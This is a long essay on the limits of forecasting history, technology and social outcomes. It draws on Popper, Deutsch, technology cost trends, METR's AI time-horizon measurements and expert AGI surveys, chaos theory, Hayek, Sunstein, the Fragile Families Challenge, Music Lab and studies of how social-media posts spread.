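Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history, so the argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Popper found this claim convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

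Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He said he had one in a separate work, which he published as *The Open Universe* (1982). The proof was meant to show that "no scientific predictor—whether a human scientist or a calculating machine" can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

A machine searching for a better battery illustrates the basic difficulty. Suppose the search will take a year, and we ask the machine today what it will find. If it has no quicker way to search, it must do the year's work before it can answer. If it has a quicker way, it can find the battery today, and the battery is no longer a future discovery.

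The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. The machine could still have good grounds for assigning an 80% probability to finding a better battery by December, before it has worked out what the battery will be made of. The logical inductor showed that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to conclusions it has not yet reached.

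Popper thought his argument left room for some social forecasting. Economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions, and he claimed to have refuted historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. Given that qualification, the third step of his argument is too broad. It follows only that we can't predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge, and we still have to work out which parts those are.

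### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

In MacIntyre's example, a forecaster in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster invents it by explaining the rim, the hub and the axle.

The example works because the forecast includes the full design. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, people didn't find that design until about 3500 BC, when they were already casting metal alloys and building canals and sailboats. It was easy to think of a rolling cylinder but hard to join it to a platform that stays still.

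A less ambitious forecaster, watching people drag a stone over logs and carry each log from the back to the front, could have predicted that somebody would eventually find a way to avoid carrying the logs. That prediction would have been correct, but the forecaster would only have identified a problem and expected someone to solve it, without describing the axle.

### Deutsch on prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch made a more recent version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it is about something nobody can know yet. He was objecting, among other things, to the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had only a 50% chance of surviving the century.

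Deutsch contrasted this estimate with Russian roulette. Anyone who knows how a revolver works can list the possible outcomes and calculate their probabilities. Nobody can do this for civilisation, he argued, because the possible outcomes depend on knowledge that people have yet to create. People in 1900, for example, had not given nuclear power even a low probability, because they had never thought of it.

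This argument goes further than Popper's, because it is directed at probabilities as well as confident predictions. But a forecaster can give a probability for an outcome without listing the inventions that might lead to it. For example, the question of whether more than eight billion people will be alive in 2100 will have a yes or no answer whatever people invent before then. And if a forecaster has answered hundreds of similar questions, we can check how well calibrated the answers were.

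Deutsch could reply that a good forecasting record in one period might not carry over to another with quite different important discoveries. This is a serious worry for forecasts of a whole century, since nobody has a record of hundreds of centuries to check, but much less so for a forecast of next year's battery prices.

### Is the premise true only by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper got his result by defining "future knowledge" as knowledge that people will have and we don't, so of course we have none of it now. In the same way, a professor could tell students that they can't know the right answers to questions whose right answers they don't know. This is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's definition likewise doesn't show that people will learn anything we haven't foreseen.

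Scientists will almost certainly keep discovering things nobody expected, and Mises Wire would agree. But the reason to think so is that they have done it so often before, which is evidence from experience and not a proof. A generalisation from experience can hold more strongly in some fields than in others. This one also rests on the record of human forecasters, and a much better forecaster might have been surprised less often.

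Mises Wire also points out that we might know some important facts about the future without knowing all of them. If economists had excellent evidence that capitalism would end, for example, Popper's argument wouldn't refute them unless he could also show that some new discovery might save capitalism.

Popper's argument also relies on a regularity in history, because it assumes that knowledge will keep influencing events as strongly as it has so far. This assumption is itself a modest forecast about the future of societies.

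### What we can know about an unknown invention

MacIntyre's example is about the design of an invention. A forecaster may care more about whether and when someone will make it, what it will cost and what it could never do.

People can sometimes predict that an invention will come because they know what it is supposed to do. Mises Wire notes that some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Scientists may even know exactly what they are looking for. Physicists described the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 and found it in 2012. Until then they didn't know whether it existed, but they could reasonably estimate the probability and plan a machine to find out.

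It is usually harder to forecast when something will be invented than whether it will be. The Higgs boson was discovered 48 years after it was predicted, and that timing depended on governments agreeing to pay for a very large collider. A Stone Age forecaster who expected an invention to end the carrying of logs could have been right about the invention but wrong about the date by thousands of years.

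Physical laws can help forecasters work out the limits of an invention before anyone has thought of it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give an example from coal power. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend. Typical plants already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even a very large improvement would only double this. If inventors achieved that and cut every other cost to zero, the electricity would still cost about a fifth of what it did before, assuming the price of coal stayed the same.

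Such limits are only as reliable as the science behind them, and people can apply them too widely. Chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold, but a nineteenth-century chemist would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever do it. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from lead in a particle accelerator.

### Forecasting costs without knowing the inventions

Solar panels show how much a forecaster can predict without knowing future designs. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices, and 82 cents in 2013. Thousands of improvements caused this fall, and nobody in 1980 could have described most of them. Yet from 1980 on, the cost fell by an average of about 10% a year.

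Farmer and Lafond tested whether people could have used such trends to make reliable forecasts. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and a long list of industrial chemicals. They then treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + μ + random shock

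The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level and doesn't tend to return to its old path. Farmer and Lafond forecast by starting from the latest cost and projecting forward the average yearly change from the last m years.

They also derived a formula for how wrong the forecast is likely to be. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same m changes, and τ is the number of years ahead, then

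average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from only m years of data, because a small error in the yearly change adds up with every year ahead. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far forward as the record goes back. Beyond that, error in the estimated drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. The fraction in front allows for K also being an estimate.

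Taking the square root gives the typical error, here in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | Based on 5 past changes | Based on 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. A typical ten-year forecast based on five changes would therefore be wrong by a factor of about 3.2, and one based on 16 changes by a factor of about 1.9.

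To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, starting from each possible date in the records and looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the previous six years of costs, which give five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected, apparently because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, which they chose to fit the errors, the predicted and actual errors agreed well.

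They then applied the method to solar panels. Their figures imply a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents a watt in 2013 prices, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The range is very wide, but a government choosing between energy technologies would still learn something from it. Experts don't always do better. For decades, they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

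But the test shows only how well the method works for technologies that keep improving, and a real forecaster also has to guess which those will be. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and they dropped 13 that weren't, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time would not have known which to drop. The study also covered only technologies with cost records, which probably leaves out many that failed early.

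Forecasters can't use the method for a technology that has no cost record yet. In 1950, for example, they couldn't have used it for solar panels, whose first practical use was on a satellite in 1958. They also can't use it to predict when a trend will suddenly change, although past changes of this kind widen its error ranges. A weaker form of Popper's argument therefore still holds. Forecasters can often predict how fast people will improve an existing technology, but they have no comparable method for predicting the first appearance of a new one.

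### Trends and dates in AI

AI is a useful current test because researchers measure its progress closely but don't know which discoveries will produce the next advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a system can complete with a given success rate.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

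Earlier that year, experts had underestimated the speed of this progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, on how long the horizon for 80% success would be at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) forecast 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

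The expert forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, so it also extended a trend, but a slower one than METR found in November. The difference matters more in longer forecasts. Over three years, a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 1,000, while a doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 35. The τ²/m term represents this danger. Because the record covers only a few years, a small mistake about the trend soon outweighs all other sources of error.

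The same experts were far less certain about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

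Forecasters have also changed their minds, and not always in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' published dates for AGI. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026.

A trend in time horizons doesn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AGI would need, so forecasters have to assume one. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, uses METR's measurements to estimate when AI will become an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two people could agree on every point of METR's graph and still disagree by years about when AI will reach that level. An AI that could replace those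 engineers might also speed up AI research, which would change the trend that the forecast relied on.

Forecasters can make useful forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built. They do best when predicting a defined measurement a year or two ahead, though even these forecasts have recently been too low. For events that depend on how useful AI becomes across the whole economy, the forecast dates span decades.

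### When the forecaster is also the inventor

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster was able to describe the wheel. The story shows that predicting an invention's design is as hard as inventing it. That is a serious obstacle for people, but it might not be for a superintelligence. If a superintelligence could design the next decade's batteries in an afternoon, it could also predict a good deal about what human engineers would find in that decade.

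A superintelligence that already understood a technology would be like a teacher watching students work on a problem the teacher has solved. The teacher knows the answer but may not know who will get there first or how long it will take. Someone who understood wheels perfectly in 6000 BC, and saw how useful they would be, might easily have expected people to invent them within a century and been wrong by more than two thousand years. Students can also find a correct solution that the teacher never considered. To predict human inventions well, a superintelligence would therefore need to understand people's tools, budgets and habits of thought as well as the technology.

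Some discoveries also require experiments. Nobody could have established by reasoning alone that the Higgs boson exists, and a superintelligence without a collider might have had to wait for the same experiment as everyone else. It could still have listed the possible results in advance and prepared for each.

A superintelligence couldn't predict its own later discoveries, for the reason Popper gave: it couldn't know today what it would first work out next year. If it became the main source of new technology, those discoveries would also matter most for the future. It could still forecast its rate of progress from past results, much as Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs.

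Being unable to predict its own discoveries might not harm a superintelligence's plans much. A new discovery usually gives an inventor more options while leaving the old ones available, so a superintelligence could make a plan that works with the technology it already has and change it if it later found something better. Unforeseen discoveries are more dangerous when a rival makes them. If several superintelligences of similar ability were competing, none could count on making each discovery before the others, and each would face the problem Popper described. Human forecasters would be worse off still, because they would have to predict the discoveries of systems better at inventing than they are.

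### From an invention to its use

Someone who knows that an invention will work and what it will cost still doesn't know what firms and governments will do with it. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from a steady exponential trend. They still extended the growth of solar energy as an illustration, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario meant to favour renewables had solar panels generating only 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use, so the extended trend was far too fast. The agency's scenario may well turn out to have been too slow.

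The same uncertainty appears in forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to the technology of a century, such as electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves about 30% for something less important than electricity. Some of this spread must come from uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, and some comes from uncertainty about how far people will use it.

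Firms' and governments' choices also affect the technology itself. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has added to the cost of coal and nuclear power. Forecasting what a reactor will cost in twenty years therefore requires predicting safety rules as well as engineering, and the rules depend partly on voters.

A low cost can make a technology's eventual adoption easier to forecast than the steps leading to it. If the new chip does the same job as its rivals at a tenth of the cost, we can reasonably expect most buyers to switch eventually, even if we can't say which firm will make it or when the minister will grant the licence. Cost is a weaker guide when people disagree about whether they want the technology at all. In 1980, engineers in France and Italy had much the same knowledge of nuclear reactors. France went on to get most of its electricity from them, while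 Italy closed all of its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident.

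## Chaos, missing data and accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test one night in April 1986, and the explosion affected energy policy in much of Europe for decades. A forecaster who understood every energy technology in 1985 would still have missed it. Small causes can have large effects, and nobody can observe all of them, so societies could be hard to forecast even if people never read forecasts, never tried to outwit each other and never invented anything.

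### Twelve bounces

Chaos is the growth of tiny differences in the starting state until they dominate what happens. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out how fast this growth can be on a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. Imagine two possible paths of the ball towards the same disk, parallel and a tiny distance d apart:

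1. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so uncertainty about the ball's position grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

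| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
| A million times smaller (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and so grows a thousandfold in a little over four. The next thousandfold improvement also adds only about four bounces.

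Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit that quantum mechanics sets on precision. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow much finer precision, and a forecast could reach nearer 22 bounces. But the atoms in the ball and the disks constantly jiggle, so an atom's width is a reasonable practical limit. In either case, more intelligence wouldn't help, because the forecaster already knows the rules and lacks only an impossibly exact measurement.

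### How far ahead anyone can see

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the forecast horizon, which Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, write as

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the starting state, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. For the pinball table, λ is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. The horizon depends mostly on λ, since even a huge reduction in δ changes the logarithm only a little. Many researchers use the rule of thumb, described in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), that forecasts are worthless after two or three times 1/λ. By then an error has grown by a factor of 7 to 20, so the rule suits a forecaster with ordinary instruments but isn't a fundamental limit.

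A chaotic system can still be predictable very far ahead. The rock beneath the Earth's crust may churn chaotically, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts 1/λ for this motion, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, at probably more than 100,000 years, so chaos doesn't limit forecasts of it on a human timescale. Whether chaos matters for a forecast depends on how fast errors grow, and for most social questions nobody has measured this.

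The formula can also overestimate how far ahead we can forecast. In the atmosphere, small eddies disturb larger ones, and the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, no number of improvements could add more than eight days in total. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and since the 1960s most of them have thought that it limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks.

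*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged this limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model's starting conditions to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and in a smaller set of 61 cases some skill remained after 33 days. Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to make these adjustments, so the method can't yet be used to forecast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, its errors fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast.

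*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out small, fast movements of the air. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same gap in four newer models. The 33 days may therefore partly reflect GraphCast's simplified atmosphere rather than the real one.

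Leaving out detail also seems to be part of why these models forecast so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of one model, Pangu-Weather, that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps, which behaved more like real air. A forecaster who wants to predict the large pattern can do better by learning the average effect of the small movements than by following each one.

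### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at nearly everything. They wrote it for AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. They assume that a superintelligence has unlimited thinking power but must obey the laws of physics. They point out that people can be close to the best possible at a task either because it is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that not even a superintelligence could do it well. Forecasting a chaotic system beyond its horizon is hard in this way. Where forecasts fail, plans that depend on them fail too, so extra intelligence helps less.

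This would matter most if people themselves were chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence at every scale, from molecules to traffic jams. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the retina. When researchers flash a light at it fewer than nine times a second, its nerve cells respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second they alternate between two responses, above 12 the responses repeat every four flashes, and above 15 they are chaotic. The evidence for the brain as a whole is much weaker. Electrical recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise.

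Heninger and Johnson are fairly open about which of their claims they can prove:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the simplified pinball table for more than a dozen or two bounces | Proved, if nobody touches the ball after launch |
| Single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically | Observed in experiments |
| The whole brain is normally chaotic | Disputed |
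| Chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in principle | Conjecture, which they call "likely" |
| Some human abilities depend on chaos that magnifies atomic-scale uncertainty | Conjecture, which they call "plausible" |
| A superintelligence would therefore find people harder to manipulate | Conjecture, which nobody has tested |

Where a brain is chaotic, the exact nerve-cell activity of even a perfect copy would stop matching the original's within about a second. A colleague's arrival at work on Monday is still nearly certain, even though the activity of her nerve cells may be unpredictable a second from now. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain are sometimes not chaotic, or are chaotic but with steady averages.

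### What the ceiling leaves open

Averages are often predictable even when individual paths are not, as Heninger and Johnson agree. Nobody can predict where a particular pinball will be after 30 bounces, but about a third of the balls that last that long will leave through each of the three gaps, because the table is symmetrical. Similarly, a meteorologist who can't forecast the weather for one day next July can still be confident that July will be warmer than January.

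Heninger and Johnson reply that in some chaotic systems the averages also drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into any of several quite different patterns. A society might do either, so forecasters have to check for each question. For slow-moving things such as the age of a population, the averages have been steady enough for good forecasts.

Critics also object that if planning required forecasts of chaotic systems, people couldn't build bridges or run airlines, yet they do. Even in pinball, Heninger notes, professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader replied that this refutes the claimed ceiling on skill, since experts can keep a ball in play almost indefinitely. The proof assumes that nobody touches the ball, whereas a player who can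 keep correcting its path needs to predict only a bounce or two ahead.

Chaos would keep a superintelligence's forecasting close to human level only if people had already found most of the usable regularities. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to show, because human forecasters are still improving. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that chaos supports the claim that a superintelligence would not know everything, but not the claim that it would have little room to outperform people. AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that chaos would let people with the help of narrower AI systems compete with a superintelligence.

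### Hayek on complex phenomena

A lack of data usually limits social forecasts before chaos does. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this the central point of his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, written for a volume in honour of Popper.

Hayek distinguished simple phenomena from complex ones by how many variables a theory needs to reproduce their typical behaviour. A few numbers are enough to describe a planet's orbit, but an economy depends on what millions of people know, want and expect, and leaving most of them out changes the result. A theory may correctly describe how such a system works, but predicting a particular event also requires the value of every variable that matters. Hayek thought nobody could ever obtain all these values for a society, and The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* quotes his phrase "actual impossibility".

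Hayek believed that social science could still predict patterns. If a government caps the price of a new chip below what it costs to make, economists can predict a shortage with some confidence, although they can't say which buyers will go without. Hayek usually compared this to Darwin's theory, which explains how species arise but doesn't predict which species will come next.

Hayek's argument is strong against a planning office that needs to know what each factory and household should get. It is weaker as a limit on all forecasters, because it rests on a judgement about how much data anyone could collect, and he wrote before people carried devices that record where they go and what they buy. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he had come closer to a proof, arguing that a mind must be more complex than whatever it fully explains, so no human mind can fully explain itself. But this does not rule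 out a more complex machine explaining a human mind, and people can forecast many things without fully explaining them.

### Sunstein's case against AI prediction

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. Far too many factors affect such outcomes, he says, and people's reactions to one another multiply them. He thinks AI fails for the same reason Hayek gave in the old dispute about socialism, that central planners could never gather the knowledge they would need to replace markets.

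Sunstein attributes the problem to missing data rather than randomness, even for coin tosses. On coins he has support from the statistician Persi Diaconis, who worked with colleagues to build a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up. An ordinary toss is therefore unpredictable only because nobody measures how the thumb flips the coin. If missing data is the problem, outcomes are unpredictable in practice but not in principle. Sunstein accepts this. According to The Regulatory Review, he grants that an AI could predict even the most complex events if it were to "know everything about everything".

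Sunstein also concedes that, given rich enough data, an AI might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system, and that the range might narrow as AI improves, though for some questions it will never narrow much. He argues in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) that algorithms are likely to be more accurate than people in many settings, because they are less biased and more consistent. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, he cited a study of judges by Crystal Yang in which only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm.

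These concessions leave a much narrower claim than the examples suggest. Nobody in 2006 could have been sure that Obama would win. But a forecaster who gave him a well-founded 15% when others gave him 2% would have had valuable information, and Sunstein offers no argument that such forecasts are impossible. Sunstein (2025) still holds in *Imperfect Oracle* that AI will not always predict accurately, "not today, not tomorrow, and not the day after". That is surely true, but it leaves open how accurate AI will become.

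### Forecasting how children's lives will go

One of Sunstein's main examples is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. They used a survey of families in large American cities with children born around 2000. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 children and their families, collected between birth and age nine. For half the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship in the household and a measure of perseverance. The teams trained their models on this half, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

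They scored the models by R², which is 0 for someone who always predicts the average and 1 for perfect prediction. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best R² for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child. The best models also did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert. The teams were forecasting six years ahead. The Regulatory Review's summary of Sunstein mistakenly says they were forecasting the following year, which would make the result far more damning.

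Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and held 114 interviews to learn what the models had missed. The best model had predicted that a boy they call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. He was taking online classes in the basement that term and played video games instead. His mother found out and moved him upstairs, and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella began to struggle after her father died. Both events happened after the last survey the teams could use, so no model could have included them.

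Other errors arose because the survey missed important facts. Hennessey had told the interviewers at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model treated her like every other child who gave that answer and predicted 2.71, but she got 1.25. Lola did much better than predicted, probably because of help from an elderly neighbour and grandparents, which the survey had not recorded.

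More facts of this kind would help, but adding them also makes each child more distinctive and leaves fewer similar children to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 facts were only a yes or a no, they could combine in more ways than there are atoms in the universe, and the teams had only 2,121 examples. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have solved this problem.

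Better models haven't raised this limit on prediction so far. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The chosen models also barely beat a formula that used only the single most informative fact, with a median gain of 0.01. They did not test the newest methods, such as models already trained on many different tables of data.

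A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to persist or develop steadily, so a forecaster can predict them largely from their past values. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, warns about a similar effect in forecasts of scientists' careers. The usual measure counts a scientist's well-cited papers and can never fall, so a model can appear accurate without predicting anything about the scientist's future work.

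Researchers still disagree about what the low scores mean. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three explanations: experts understand child development less well than they thought, the samples are too small, or the outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Some evidence suggests that data are part of the problem. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch study of who would have a child, in which a small survey gave better predictions than government records on far more people, largely because people in the survey were asked whether they intended to have one. But a forecaster could foresee the deaths and basements only by gathering new information during the six years, which would shorten the forecast.

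### When accidents don't cancel out

Accidents in individual lives matter less in forecasts of a total. Suppose 1,000 firms each decide independently whether to buy the new chip, and each is as likely to buy as not. Nobody can predict one firm's decision, but the number of buyers will almost certainly be between 450 and 550. If every firm copies the first one, however, the number will be either 0 or 1,000, and as hard to predict as the first firm's decision.

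Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested what copying does to a market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers sent some visitors at random to a version of the site that showed only the songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds", where each visitor could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the experiment in effect repeated the same market eight times.

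The worlds produced different hits. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Both effects grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. Quality, measured by the independent group's choices, still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among independent listeners, came first in one world and 40th in another.

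Even perfect knowledge of all 48 songs could not have identified the winner, because the same songs did not always have the same success. Someone who also knew every visitor's taste and the order in which visitors would arrive might have done much better, but no record company has that information.

In a later experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could last. They let a song market develop, then showed new visitors the popularity rankings upside down. Most songs moved towards their false positions, much as a sound bank fails once depositors believe it will. But the very best songs gradually recovered. This suggests that the limit on forecasting is slightly looser over longer periods, when forecasts based on quality can become more reliable.

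### How far a post will spread

Music Lab had a few hundred listeners in each world. Travis Martin, Jake Hofman, Watts and two colleagues studied copying on a much larger scale in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). They took about 850 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to popular websites, and tried to predict how many times other users would pass each one on. They used only what was known when each post appeared, such as its subject, its author's followers and how far the author's earlier posts had spread. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. Most of its predictive power came from the author's past success, and details of the post itself added little.

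Such a result alone can't show whether the model was poor or the task impossible. So Martin and colleagues also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they knew exactly how infectious each post was. Good predictions were possible if all posts were equally infectious and the forecaster knew how infectious they were. But accuracy fell a long way when the posts varied slightly or the forecaster's estimate was slightly off. As in chaos, small errors about the start became large errors about the result. The researchers concluded that even unlimited data would leave forecasts well short of certainty, and that the realistic limit was probably not far above what they had achieved. The simulation supports this for networks like the artificial one but doesn't prove it for Twitter.

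Forecasters can do much better if they wait until a post has started to spread. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Justin Cheng and colleagues studied Facebook photos that had been shared five times. About half of these photos went on to reach at least ten shares, and a model could predict whether a given photo would do so with nearly 80% accuracy. The speed of the first shares was the most useful clue. Many researchers have since improved these forecasts with more elaborate models that estimate a post's final reach from its first minutes or hours, but this work doesn't show that anyone could have picked out the post before it began to spread.

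## How good AI forecasters have become

Martin and colleagues thought forecasts of how far a Twitter post will spread were already near the realistic limit. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that trained people have already removed nearly all the rest. In chess, by contrast, human limitations leave a machine plenty of room to do better. The Fragile Families Challenge, in which elaborate models barely beat a simple formula, fits their view.

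When they wrote, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. By the end of 2026 the two were about level.

### What would refute the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people, particularly teams that can use simple automated tools. To refute them, an AI would therefore have to beat a good team, not just the average person or a lone expert. It would have to do so on political questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, and on enough of them to rule out luck. It would also have to win by a margin that matters, and people could disagree about how large a margin "meaningfully" requires.

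A tie between AI and human forecasters fits the view that people are already near the limit, since AI should then catch up with them and stop improving. It also fits the possibility that AI will far surpass people, since it would have to match them first. Only the results of the following years can show which is right.

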